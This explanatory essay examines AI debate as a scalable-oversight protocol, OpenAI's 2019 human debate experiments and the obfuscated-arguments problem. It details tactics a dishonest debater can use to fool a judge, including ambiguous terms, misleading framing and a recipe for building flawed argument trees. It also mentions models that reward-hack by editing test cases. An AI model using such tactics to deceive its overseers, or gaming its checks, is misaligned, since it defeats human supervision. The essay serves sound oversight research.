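# Do rankings of AI debate protocols hold when the debaters are trained to win?

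## Debate, its rival protocols, and what a change of ranking means

Debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more or reason better than whoever checks their work. Two AI systems argue against each other before a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, whose verdict decides which system earns a reward. Irving, Christiano and Amodei set out the idea at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Debate is one of several oversight protocols, which are sets of rules by which a weaker judge evaluates the work or claims of a stronger system. The field that studies these protocols is called scalable oversight.

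Researchers compare these protocols by giving a judge similar questions under each one and counting how often the judge answers correctly. Most of these experiments use debaters who have not been trained to win, either people or ordinary language models given a prompt. But debate is a training method, so a developer who adopted it would train the debaters to win. It therefore matters in practice whether the protocol that ranks first with untrained debaters still ranks first with trained ones.

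### Why anyone wants a weaker judge

Developers can reward a model for being right when a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and competitive programming. Plenty of work has no such checker. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, gives summaries of very long documents and open-ended research as examples. Checkers can also fail. According to *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), AI systems in slightly misconfigured programming environments often edit the test cases to make them always pass.

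Developers rely on ratings for everything else. The ratings come from people in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and from another model in reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). Both methods reinforce whatever raises the rating, including outputs that exploit the rater's mistakes. Christiano and Wiblin (2026) say in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* that training now produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat to get them, and that penalizing cheating sometimes teaches a model to cheat more cleverly.

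The gap between rater and model will probably also widen. Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team, wrote in 2023 that "humans won't be able to reliably supervise AI systems much smarter than us" (quoted in Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*). If they are right, supervisors will unavoidably be weaker than the systems they supervise and will need those systems' help.

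Irving and colleagues note that people can recognise some things they cannot do, such as a good backflip by an oddly built robot. Other answers have flaws too subtle for a person to spot, but a second AI system could point them out. If an alleged flaw is itself hard to judge, the first system can point out what is wrong with the allegation, and the exchange can continue until it reaches something the judge can settle.

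### The debate game

Both debaters see a question and state their answers, which may agree. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, for instance the debater who said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum, meaning one debater's gain is the other's loss, so neither benefits from letting the other's mistake pass. In training, one model plays both sides and learns from the verdicts, much as programs learned Go by playing copies of themselves. This is called self-play. After training, the model can answer questions directly, without a debate.

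"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which is warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes two weeks. The judge never sees a full comparison of the two places. The debate follows one line through a large tree of possible arguments, and that line is good evidence about the tree only if each debater chose the strongest reply available.

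A second example from the same paper, on counting primes, shows the condition more clearly. Suppose the question is how many primes lie in a range of about a million numbers. Alice states a total and a count for each half of the range. If her total is false, at least one of the half-counts is also false, and Bob names that half. Alice then splits it in the same way. After twenty halvings, the dispute concerns a single number, which the judge can test. If both players are perfect, Alice does best to give the true total at the start, because Bob would otherwise follow the error down to that single number.

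But suppose the rules and the judge stay the same and Bob can't tell which half is false. Alice can put the whole error into one half at every split, so if Bob guesses, he will follow it through all twenty splits in only about one in a million debates. In the rest, he at some point picks a half where her count is true, she tells the truth from there on, and she wins with a false total.

The formal version of the argument makes the same assumption, that both debaters play optimally. Irving and colleagues model the judge as an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time is bounded by a fixed power of the question's length. A judge alone computes H(q) for a question q. With one helper, who supplies supporting material x, the verdict becomes ∃x H(q, x), which is true if some x makes the judge say yes. With a second debater, who replies with y, it becomes ∃x ∀y H(q,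 x, y), which is true if some x makes the judge say yes whatever the reply. If the number of turns can grow polynomially, the game can decide any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Writing ∃ assumes that Alice finds a winning statement whenever one exists, and writing ∀ assumes the same of Bob's refutations. Irving and colleagues call this an analogy and do not expect real systems to reach all of PSPACE.

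Their one machine experiment used players close to that ideal, on a toy problem. The judge was an image classifier that had to identify a handwritten digit from a few pixels. An honest debater and a liar took turns revealing pixels, and the liar had to name a false digit in advance. A search program chose the moves, running 10,000 trial continuations per move against the same judge that would give the verdict. The judge's accuracy was 59.4% with six random pixels and 88.9% with six pixels from a debate. With four pixels the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. When the liar did not have to name a digit in advance, accuracy in debate dropped to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four, so a small rule change made the judge much less accurate when the players were strong. The overall result is encouraging, but the liar could reveal only true pixels, whereas a debater arguing in words can make false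 statements.

### A hope about optimal play

The proposal's central claim is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If this holds, the hope is that in every Nash equilibrium (a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by switching alone), both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can.

This claim assumes fully optimized players. No practical system plays optimally, so what matters is how debaters behave near the optimum. The paper expresses the hope that such debaters would also be honest, but calls this "far from a solid argument". It also describes how training could cycle. Both debaters could become honest and, without practice, forget how to expose lies, so that the first to return to lying would win. The announcement that accompanied the paper, OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), acknowledges that nothing guarantees that debate will reach optimal play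 or correct statements.

Later theory still guarantees accurate supervision only after the debaters' training on the judge's signal has converged, as Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) point out in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. Their own experiments, like most earlier ones, used models without this training as a proxy for trained debaters.

Two pairs of debaters can both be optimal, in different senses, and leave the judge with very different error rates. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) constructs a case in which a proposer and a responder debate over T rounds. If both minimize their worst-case loss, the protocol reaches the wrong result in at least a quarter of the rounds on average, although the proposer's own expected loss never exceeds 1.5. The errors arise because every strategy open to the responder counts as optimal under this criterion,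 including ones that refute nothing. If both instead minimize worst-case regret (roughly, how far they fall short of the best they could have done in hindsight), the expected number of mistakes is at most 1.5 however long the debate runs.

### The protocols that debate competes with

Experiments usually compare debate with consultancy. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues had a judge question a single expert whose assigned answer was wrong half the time. They meant this as a worst case of RLHF, in which raters cannot tell true from false and the model learns only to sound truthful. As Kenton and colleagues pointed out in 2024, consultancy is easy for debate to beat because the consultant must argue for the wrong answer so often.

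In his 2024 essay *Open consultancy*, Roger changed the rule to let the adviser pick its own answer. He argued that this can work even with an AI system that may be scheming, provided training makes its answers and justifications as convincing as possible. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) prefer this version as a baseline because it removes the critic without forcing the adviser to defend a false answer.

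In judge-only training, a model writes an answer, a judge scores it, and the score is the reward, with no opponent arguing the other side. This is ordinary RLAIF, and it is what a developer would probably do without debate, so it is a more important comparison than consultancy. Some papers call it consultancy as well, so a report that debate "beats consultancy" can mean that debate beat an adviser with a 50% chance of having to lie, or it can mean the much more significant result that debate beat the standard way of training models with an AI judge.

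The debate protocol has also changed. In the proposer–critic form, one debater, the proposer, offers a solution, and the other, the critic, argues that it is wrong. In the 2026 experiments by Kenton and colleagues, the judge votes eight times on each debate; if six votes favour the proposer, the proposer receives a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Some versions add a rebuttal by the proposer. Elasky and colleagues let the critic agree with the proposer when it finds the solution correct. Both debaters can then win or both can lose, so the game is no longer zero-sum.

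### Accurate verdicts and accurate answers

Judge accuracy is how often the judge's verdict matches the truth, and proposer accuracy is how often the proposer's own answer is correct, whatever the judge decides. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) measures judge accuracy in debate by having two copies of one model argue for opposite answers. For consultancy, it averages judge accuracy over two runs, one in which the adviser argues for the correct answer and one in which it argues for the wrong answer. Older experiments with assigned sides could not report proposer accuracy, because the experimenter chose the answers.

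Judge accuracy and proposer accuracy can rank protocols differently. In a made-up example, the proposer under one protocol is right 60% of the time, and the judge accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 90% of wrong ones, so judge accuracy is 90%. Under another protocol, the proposer is right 80% of the time, but a harsh judge accepts only half of the correct answers and 5% of the wrong ones. Judge accuracy is then 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.95, or 59%. The second protocol produces better answers but much less accurate verdicts. Training could plausibly lead to this result, because the judge still accepts correct answers at ten times the rate of wrong ones, so the reward still favors correct answers. The research group Arcadia Alignment treats proposer accuracy as the measure that counts because a judge's signal need only be informative on average.

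The verdicts still matter, because a developer without an answer key cannot measure proposer accuracy, and judge hacking (winning verdicts by exploiting the judge's errors) may show up in the verdicts before it damages the answers. Kenton and colleagues track both proposer accuracy and the judge's verdicts. For the judge, they use the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is zero when verdicts carry no information about correctness. Raw accuracy would be high even for a judge that accepts everything from a proposer that is usually right.

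### Rank reversal

V(P, k) is the accuracy of protocol P at optimization pressure k, which is how hard selection or training has pushed the debaters towards winning the verdict. A rank reversal between protocols A and B occurs when V(A, k) − V(B, k) changes sign as k grows.

The judge, the questions and the accuracy measure have to stay fixed, because changing any of them can also change the sign. In one analysis in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate raised accuracy from 84.85% to 90.40% with GPT-5.2 as judge and lowered it from 85.26% to 78.95% with Claude Sonnet 4, though the drop falls short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.068). If real, that difference would be due to the judge, since the pressure did not change. If protocol A gets worse under pressure but stays ahead of B, the ranking has not reversed.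 To detect a reversal, an experimenter has to test both protocols at two or more levels of k. In practice k might be the number of training steps, or the N in best-of-N, which means sampling N outputs and keeping the one that scores highest.

An example with invented numbers shows how a ranking could reverse. A dishonest debater tries n arguments and needs only one to succeed. Under protocol A, each argument has a 2% chance of finding a flaw in the protocol that always fools the judge. Under protocol B, the judge errs in 15% of cases regardless of the arguments, and in the remaining 85% each argument has a 0.1% chance of fooling the judge.

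If the attempts are independent, all n fail under protocol A with probability 0.98ⁿ, so the error rate is 1 − 0.98ⁿ. Under protocol B, the judge is right only if the case is not among the 15% and all n attempts fail, so the error rate is 1 − 0.85 × 0.999ⁿ.

| Arguments tried (n) | Error rate under A | Error rate under B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 15.1% |
| 8 | 14.9% | 15.7% |
| 9 | 16.6% | 15.8% |
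| 100 | 86.7% | 23.1% |

Setting the two rates equal gives n = ln 0.85 / ln(0.98/0.999), about 8.5, so the ranking reverses between the eighth argument and the ninth. Someone who tested both protocols at n = 1 would choose A because its error rate there is 13 percentage points lower. If the debaters then tried a hundred arguments, the judge would be wrong most of the time. The test at n = 1 was accurate, but it could not show how much of each error rate was there from the start and how much would grow as debaters tried more arguments.

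The example assumes that the honest side does not improve as the dishonest side tries more arguments, and the reversal depends on this assumption. If the honest debater gets better at refutation, so that the chance per argument under A falls to 2% divided by n, the error rate under A stays near 2% however large n becomes. Even a much slower improvement, to 2% divided by the square root of n, prevents the reversal. At n = 100 the error rate is then 18% under A and 23% under B, and A's rate is lower at every other n too.

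There are good reasons to expect some improvement. Irving and colleagues require debaters of roughly equal strength, which self-play provides because the same model learns both to attack and to defend. Khan and colleagues found that as debaters became more persuasive, the advantage of arguing for the correct answer grew. Michael and colleagues attributed 46% of the wrong verdicts in their human debates to the honest debater missing an argument or a piece of evidence, the kind of mistake that more skill should prevent. The last two studies, however, used questions about short stories, with quotations that the judge could trust, so an honest debater could nearly always quote evidence for the correct answer.

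Evidence from other tasks is less encouraging. Arcadia Alignment applied best-of-N to coding problems, grid puzzles and formal proofs, and found that optimizing the critic as well as the proposer made almost no difference to proposer accuracy overall. The experiment used 28 questions, so it could have missed a small benefit, and its critic was instructed to attack correct solutions too, so it was only sometimes the honest side. An honest debater may also be unable to answer an obfuscated argument from an equally strong opponent. An obfuscated argument is a long case for a false conclusion, with a flaw that both debaters know exists but neither can locate.

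## OpenAI's human debates of 2019 and how their rules changed

The 2018 debate proposal included a game in which two people argued over whether a hidden picture showed a cat or a dog, and each could reveal one pixel to the judge. Irving and colleagues put the game on a website but left formal tests of whether honesty wins to later work. In the second half of 2019, an OpenAI team called Reflection-Humans studied the same question with much harder material. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe in *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* (2020) how the debates went wrong and how the team rewrote the rules in response.

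### People in place of the models

Two expert debaters stood in for highly capable AI systems, and a judge without their expertise picked the winner. One debater defended the correct answer honestly throughout, while the other defended a clearly worse one. The team wanted judges to find the correct answer more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide.

Most questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that take careful thought but little mathematics. One is about what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The level stays the same, because the ice displaces its own weight of water and the air weighs almost nothing. The team looked for questions that attentive judges often got wrong and debaters reliably got right, with no single decisive argument for the answer. Few questions met these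 criteria. A puzzle about slinkies failed because neither the debaters nor the experimenters could easily explain the behavior shown in videos. Other puzzles failed when someone preparing the dishonest case found it quite reasonable.

Assigning one debater to be honest makes sense if the aim is to learn which strategy the rules reward. If judges prefer honesty to every dishonest strategy more than half the time, then honest play is optimal, whatever judges do when both debaters lie. Barnes and colleagues therefore told judges to assume that at least one debater never lies or misleads. They acknowledge that this could cause problems in training, because a model that starts out partly dishonest needs a reward for becoming a little more honest, and a judge who reliably favours only complete honesty might not provide one.

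### From measuring to breaking

OpenAI first planned an ordinary statistical experiment. Debaters would alternate free-text statements of up to 350 characters, and workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, would judge the transcripts. The team would compare the judges' accuracy with two baselines. The easier one was their accuracy before reading anything. The harder one was their accuracy after reading a single explanation of either the correct answer or an incorrect one, much like consultancy without the chance to ask questions.

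The team gave up this plan for several reasons. Mechanical Turk workers rushed, and screening for smart ones did not guarantee good data. Even very smart, motivated judges who could talk to the debaters and spent about an hour on a debate did not reliably reach the right verdict.

That changed what seemed worth measuring. A good liar can still win regularly under a protocol that beats a baseline by several points. In theory the honest debater should have a systematic advantage, because they can always steer towards the flaw in the other side's case. So the team adopted the 90% target and added a looser requirement, that participants should feel that dishonest answers were at a fundamental disadvantage. Checking debates against this standard was also much quicker than collecting enough judgments for a comparison.

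From then on, the team ran debates under the current rules. If the honest debater won reliably, they planned to test the rules further with more debates, harder questions, outside adversaries or a bounty. If the honest debater lost, they defined the problem as precisely as they could, designed a rule to fix it, and started again. They hoped to end with either rules that held up against the most devious play available or a dishonest strategy that no rule could stop.

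This loop puts a kind of optimization pressure on debaters, since dishonest players can drop the tactics that fail and repeat the ones that work. But the rules and the players' skill change together, so it is hard to compare two protocols at the same level of pressure.

### Free text and evasion

Free text made it easy for the dishonest debater to dodge questions. In one debate about a melting iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice had frozen unevenly, so that its density varied. The dishonest debater stalled by pretending not to know what "density varying" meant, then asked a question of their own to take control of the conversation. Judges found it hard to track which objections a debater had answered. The two sides often ended up repeating the most compelling part of their case in slightly different words.

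Dishonest debaters also won by controlling the framing. They broke the problem down in a misleading way and then made claims that were each true but together led to the wrong answer. An honest debater who could only criticize such an argument seemed to do worse than one who could build an argument first.

More careful reading would probably not have fixed this. In a 2021 interview with Filan on the AI safety podcast AXRP, Barnes described a judge listening to two physicists who each say the other has made a mistake. A judge who does not understand the problem cannot tell which accusation to pursue, however closely they listen. The debaters usually can, so the team looked for rules that would use the debaters' knowledge.

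### Recursion on one claim

Under the structured rules, both debaters move at the same time. Each supports a position with two to four claims, all within 250 characters, and then lists objections to the other's argument, again within 250 characters. The debater under attack can concede an objection, which then becomes part of their argument, or challenge it. One challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round, in which one debater defends the original claim and the other defends the objection. Barnes and colleagues call this step recursion. When the debate reaches a set depth or no challenged objections remain, the judge decides the current round, and its winner wins the whole debate.

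The researchers illustrate the rules with a small version of the prime-counting game. The debaters start by disagreeing about how many primes there are up to 20. In two steps, they narrow the dispute to whether there are one or two primes between 5 and 10, which almost anyone can judge.

Under these rules a debater gains little by changing the subject, because the verdict depends on one narrow claim. Simultaneous moves also stop either side from framing the problem first. But the rules do not fully solve the framing problem, because if every claim in a misleading argument is true, the honest debater has no false claim to recurse on. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (December 2020) describes a later remedy. Each round also includes the question of which answer is better given everything claimed in that round. The honest debater can recurse on that question and explain there why the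 true claims mislead.

Recursion also made ambiguity more useful to the dishonest debater, because recursion separates a claim from its context. The Alignment Newsletter's 2020 summary of the work gives a simple example, in which the dishonest debater claims that there are five primes between 0 and 10, three between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. They list 2, 3 and 5 if challenged on the first group, and 5 and 7 if challenged on the second. Each answer is fine by itself, and a judge who sees only one of them will not notice that 5 has been counted twice.

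The same thing happened in the physics debates, where it was harder to spot. A dishonest debater argued that an iceberg which loses its trapped air settles deeper and displaces more water, making the tub overflow. "The iceberg" can mean the ice alone or the ice together with its air bubble. The ice alone does displace more water once the air has gone, but the tub would overflow only if the ice and bubble together displaced more, and they don't. The debater used whichever meaning suited the part of the argument under attack.

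Honest debaters could try to explain the switch, but this used up some of their limited characters and did not work reliably. The judge could not simply penalize vague language either, because honest debaters were inevitably vague too. Barnes and colleagues found several reasonable meanings for the phrase "the displacement due to the iceberg" alone, even though a layperson can follow the concepts in that problem.

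### Cross-examination

Barnes first thought of making debaters write down in advance every claim they might need. She told Filan that this was hopeless, because an opponent could always ask about something not on the list. The replacement came from a conversation with Chelsea Voss. A debater may question a copy of the opponent, taken at the moment the opponent wrote the disputed statement. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument was later attacked, so it can't tailor its answer to the attack. Each question and each answer can be at most 200 characters. The questioner can ask roughly ten times and show the judge the most useful answer.

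In the iceberg debate, the honest debater would ask whether "displacement" covers both the ice and the air or just the ice. If the copy says just the ice, the honest debater attacks the step from greater displacement to spilled water. If it says both, the honest debater attacks the claim that the iceberg sinks lower, since the air escapes instead of sinking. If copies give different answers, the honest debater can quote the contradiction. A copy might also refuse to choose. The team hoped the honest debater could then rephrase the question and, if that failed, quote the evasive reply.

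The rule also extends what debate can do in theory, from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in exponential time. The reason is much the same as in the iceberg case. Suppose a dishonest debater lies about the result of an enormous computation. If each intermediate state of the computer's memory were short enough to write down, the honest debater could find the error by repeatedly choosing the faulty half of the computation, as in the prime-counting game. But when the states are too long for the judge to read, the dishonest debater can give only a vague description of the midpoint, which may fit either half.

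Cross-examination lets the honest debater ask a copy of the dishonest debater for individual bits of any state in the computation. If the copy's answers are consistent, the dishonest debater has in effect committed to the entire computation, and the honest debater can trace the error to a single step that involves only a few bits. If the dishonest debater then changes one of those bits to make the step look valid, earlier copies will contradict the change. The argument assumes that the honest debater can predict the copies' answers, which is plausible if both debaters are copies of one model and share its internal state.

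Theoretical work still uses cross-examination. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) presents it as an established extension of debate, and Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) analyse a later version of it in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*.

The human experiments could only approximate the rule, since nobody can copy a person. In one version, a debater who got an unexpected answer could send the debate back to the round in question, fix the answer and replay the rest. This version depends on good faith, because a losing debater could keep doing so forever.

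Another version used teams of two. One member of each team waited outside the room, then read the debate only up to the disputed statement and answered the same question as their teammate. The challenger's partner tried to tell the two answers apart, and a correct guess won the debate. Barnes and colleagues had not tested this version when they published it, and a commenter soon pointed out that a team that expects to lose should always challenge, since a blind guess wins half the time.

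Barnes and colleagues wrote that cross-examination seemed to help in practice. But the good-faith version depends on dishonest players cooperating with the rule meant to catch them, and a model trained to win would have no reason to cooperate.

### Who chooses where to recurse

The structured rules left open who picks the objection for the next round. The choice matters because the verdict on that one objection decides the debate. The team gave the choice to the dishonest debater, who could then target any point in the honest case that was true but hard to defend in 250 characters. This was the conservative option, because an honest debater who wins under this rule should also win under a fairer one.

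Giving human players the choice of branch is an easy way to build worst-case pressure into an experiment. People may be much weaker than a trained model at finding the best line of attack, and the choice makes up for some of that weakness. But they can choose only among objections that somebody has already raised, so it doesn't make up for arguments they never think of.

The team later considered choosing at random between the two debaters' preferred branches. This let a dishonest debater repeat the same question each time they got control, so the debate never reached anything the judge could settle. The remedy was to deduct a small part of a debater's score each time they chose. An honest debater who knows where the flaw is can lose points several times and recover them by exposing it, while a dishonest debater attacking a sound argument keeps losing points and finds nothing. A protocol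 whose debates usually end in draws would be useless, and Barnes told Filan that the deduction was necessary because the team worried about forced draws as much as dishonest wins.

Another change was to how debates about probabilities were scored. Suppose the honest debater correctly says that a claim is 98% likely, and the dishonest debater says 99.99%. The claim turns out true 98% of the time, and each time the dishonest answer looks slightly better and wins. Debaters trained to win as often as possible would therefore learn to exaggerate, even if the judge made no mistakes. Barnes and Christiano replaced wins with a scoring rule that gives accurate probabilities the best average score. Under a logarithmic score, for instance, the exaggerator scores about 0.02 points more than the honest debater when the claim is true and about 5.3 points less when it is false. The team found this problem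 with the reward by thinking about training as well as by watching people play.

### Failures found, but no measured reversal

The team changed its preferred protocol twice as dishonest play exposed new weaknesses, first from free text to recursion and then to recursion with cross-examination. This shows that a protocol can seem sound in theory and fail once someone plays it strategically, but it isn't evidence of a rank reversal, because nothing suggests that free text ever worked better than the later protocols, even against weak dishonest play. Barnes and colleagues give no table of accuracy by protocol and describe no test in which equally skilled debaters played under two sets of rules.

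Barnes told Filan that "experiments" was "a slightly strong word" for the work, and that the detailed rules were in one sense irrelevant. Changing them was a way to find out which problems a new rule could fix and which were more fundamental.

At about the same time, the research organization Ought (2020) published the kind of accuracy figures that are missing for OpenAI's protocols, but for a related method. Each judge saw one step of an argument about a film review, and Ought combined the judgments to decide whether the main claim was true. Across 49 arguments, accuracy was 55% with the claim alone, 65% with one level of supporting evidence and 69% with two. But Ought chose the settings for combining judgments after seeing the data, and could not tell whether two levels were better than one. Detecting a reversal in the ranking of OpenAI's protocols would have required many more than 49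 debates, with dishonest debaters at two or more skill levels.

Free text may also have failed partly because of these particular questions. Michael and colleagues returned to free text in 2023, let judges question the debaters, and added quotations that judges could trust. They did not find obfuscated arguments to be a significant problem. Physics puzzles offer no such quotations, so a judge has less to rely on when the debaters disagree.

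The rigor of the tests depended on a small group of skilled people. Most of the testing was internal, with help from contractors, and in at least one debate Barnes played both sides. In August 2020 Barnes advertised for outsiders to play the dishonest role who were good at physics, "very good at argumentation and deception", and convinced that a dishonest strategy should win. They would face trained honest debaters. OpenAI offered honest debaters $30 an hour and ideally wanted them for at least five hours a week for two months or more. If the rules held, the team expected to recruit more adversaries or offer prizes for dishonest wins.

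Crowd workers returned only as judges. To qualify, they had to answer all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics problem wrong, which kept out people who might already know the answer to a debate question. Even with good judges, the debates could reveal only the tactics that this small group of debaters discovered. By December 2020 the team had a rule to counter nearly every tactic on its list, but none for arguments too large for either debater to check.

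## The obfuscated-arguments problem

Under OpenAI's 2019 rules, the judge assumed that a debater's argument was correct if the other debater could not show a flaw in it. Barnes and colleagues saw early on that a dishonest debater could exploit this with a very large and slightly flawed argument. In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported that their later rules still had this weakness and that they had no fix. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that the honest debater could not find.

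The weakness goes back to the original proposal, in which Irving and colleagues let a debater win by exposing one flaw, however many other arguments the opponent has made. In competitive debating, by contrast, a speaker loses credit for every argument left unanswered. The one-flaw rule lets a short debate stand in for a huge tree of possible arguments, but it helps the honest debater only if they know where the flaw is.

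Irving and others had pointed out years earlier that the best move in a debate might take more computation than any debater has. Barnes and Christiano say their only new contribution is the observation, from debates between people, that a dishonest debater arguing in ordinary language could frequently create this situation, and that the result was hard to tell from honest play.

### What the judge sees

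An obfuscated argument is invalid because a few of its steps are wrong, but it has too many steps for any simple search to find the wrong ones. Both debaters know the conclusion is false, but even the one who wrote the argument doesn't know where the errors are. The honest debater can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

The problem also requires that the honest debater be unable to convince the judge that a critic should be expected to find any flaw that exists in the argument. That claim may be untrue of the argument in question. It may also be true but impossible to convey, for example because the debater knows it from having seen many similar problems.

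An honest argument of the same size, for a true conclusion, can also be one that a few errors would invalidate. The dishonest debater can then say that it must contain an error somewhere but that they can't tell where. The judge again has a complicated argument, one debater who says to trust it and another who says not to. Any step the judge checks will always be correct in the honest argument and almost always correct in the obfuscated one.

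A judge who checks only a few steps of a long argument learns little about whether it is sound. Suppose the judge thinks it equally likely that an argument is sound or that exactly one of its 1,024 steps is false. The judge checks 20 steps at random and finds them all correct. A sound argument would always pass this check, and the flawed one would pass about 98% of the time, so the judge should raise the probability that the argument is sound only from 50% to about 50.5%.

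### A construction in formal logic

Barnes and Christiano show how to build such an argument with nothing but "if … then" statements. The dishonest debater wants to defend a false claim F. They pick an unrelated statement A that neither debater can settle and that is true with probability one half. They then assert two things:

- A
- A ⇒ F (if A is true, then F is true)

Together these imply F, which is false, so at least one of them must be false. "If X then Y" is false only when X is true and Y is false. So if A is true, A ⇒ F is false, and if A is false, A ⇒ F is true. The honest debater knows that exactly one of the two claims is wrong, but can only guess which.

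The dishonest debater then defends each claim with two more, using new statements B and C that are also true with probability one half. They support A with B ⇒ A and (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A, and they support A ⇒ F with C ⇒ (A ⇒ F) and (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F). These four claims are the leaves of the tree, the claims at the ends of its branches. The table gives their truth values for all eight combinations of truth values for A, B and C, with F always false.

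| A | B | C | B ⇒ A | (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A | C ⇒ (A ⇒ F) | (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true | true | FALSE | true |
| true | true | false | true | true | true | FALSE |
| true | false | true | true | true | FALSE | true |
| true | false | false | true | true | true | FALSE |
| false | true | true | FALSE | true | true | true |
| false | true | false | FALSE | true | true | true |
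| false | false | true | true | FALSE | true | true |
| false | false | false | true | FALSE | true | true |

Every row has exactly one false leaf. If A, B and C are independent, the eight rows are equally likely, so each leaf has a one-quarter chance of being the false one.

The debater supports A with B ⇒ A and ¬B ⇒ A. The simpler pair, B and B ⇒ A, also implies A, but B might be false when A is true, which would add a false claim to a part of the tree that had none. If the debater kept splitting claims with the simpler pair, about a third of the leaves would eventually be false, and the honest debater would soon find one by luck. With B ⇒ A and ¬B ⇒ A, a true claim always splits into two true claims and a false claim into one true and one false, so a tree that starts from a false claim has only one false leaf, however large it grows.

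After d levels of splitting, an argument has 2^d leaves, one of which is false. Checking m different leaves at random finds the false one with probability m/2^d. With ten levels, the argument has 1,024 leaves, so checking 20 of them finds the false one about 2% of the time. With twenty levels, checking 20 leaves finds it about once in 50,000 tries.

A recursive debate follows a single path through the tree, so the dishonest debater never has to write the whole tree out. At ten levels, with two claims per level, they need to state only twenty claims. The honest debater would have to search all 1,024 leaves to be sure of finding the error. The hope in *AI safety via debate* was that lying would be harder than refuting a lie, but here refuting the lie is much harder.

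### Factoring a large number

The logical construction uses arbitrary statements, which a judge would find strange. Barnes and Christiano also give an example from cryptography. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes, and nobody has published them. The debaters are asked whether the number has any prime factors besides itself.

The honest debater says that RSA-2048 has factors, because a standard test shows that it is not prime. (Such tests can establish that a number is composite without finding its factors.) To prove that the test is reliable, the debater claims that some lemma is true and that the lemma implies the test is always right about composite numbers. The dishonest debater says that RSA-2048 has no factors. They claim that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above it, and they choose X so that the two claims seem about equally likely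 to be true.

For this to work exactly, the debate has to cover only possible factors below the square root of RSA-2048. One of the number's two factors is below the square root and the other is above it, so in a debate over the full range, the honest debater could always work out one side of X that must contain a factor. With the range restricted, exactly one of the two claims is false, and the honest debater has no way to tell which. A debater who could reliably tell could factor the number by repeatedly halving the range.

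The dishonest debater can make the same kind of accusation as the honest one, saying that the proof of the primality test contains a mistake but that they don't know which step is wrong.

Barnes and Christiano do not think this example would defeat debate in practice. The honest debater could explain that a mistake in the proof of a primality test is much easier to find than the factors of RSA-2048. Failing to find a mistake is therefore good evidence that the proof is correct, while failing to find a factor is no evidence that none exists. The judge could also learn to reject any argument that depends on solving a famously hard problem. One reader asked why the judge couldn't check every step of the honest proof. In her 2021 interview with Filan, Barnes more or less granted the point, saying that this proof would not be very long.

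Barnes and Christiano note that mathematicians have sometimes believed incorrect proofs for years, so failing to find a mistake in a proof is not always strong evidence that the proof is correct.

### Physics arguments

As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, obfuscated arguments were possible for every physics question they had studied. They drew argument trees for three, about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string.

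One of the trees defends the wrong answer "It speeds up". The dishonest debater answers yes to the two subquestions directly beneath it, and together these answers are supposed to show that "It speeds up" is correct. Each yes rests on further subquestions, and so on down the tree. The argument fails if any answer does not follow from the answers beneath it, or if any dishonest answer is obviously worse than the honest answer to the same subquestion. Barnes and Christiano saw no easy way to find the error without looking at every node. At all the early branch points, it was unclear which half of the tree contained the mistake.

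They also describe how to write these arguments. The dishonest debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if their answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. The subclaim has to sound like something an honest debater would say and be substantial enough to support the answer if the judge accepts it. The debater argues for the subclaim, argues that it implies the answer, and then does the same for each of those arguments. After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has collected many false claims that they are allowed to assume, which make it easy to defend a false answer.

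Judges can't reject arguments just for being long and complicated, because the honest ones were too. In the honest trees that Barnes and Christiano drew for comparison, about 30 nodes covered less than half of the argument. The largest disagreement at any leaf was between probabilities of about 100% and 96%. To side with the honest debater, a judge often had to be at least 99% confident in a claim, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to expect. In the honest argument for a question called "Three bergs", one node was so poorly supported that the honest debater would probably have lost if the judge had ruled on it. To fix it, the debater would have had to explain all the forces on the iceberg.

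Judges also cannot evaluate an argument by asking whether it matches the debater's real reasons for believing the answer, because an honest expert may have reached the answer through shortcuts and intuition. To persuade a layperson, the expert has to justify those intuitions or build a different argument without them.

### What recursion needed from the honest debater

Recursion, which had seemed the best remedy for evasion, works only if the honest debater knows which claim to pursue. When an argument is obfuscated, the honest debater doesn't know.

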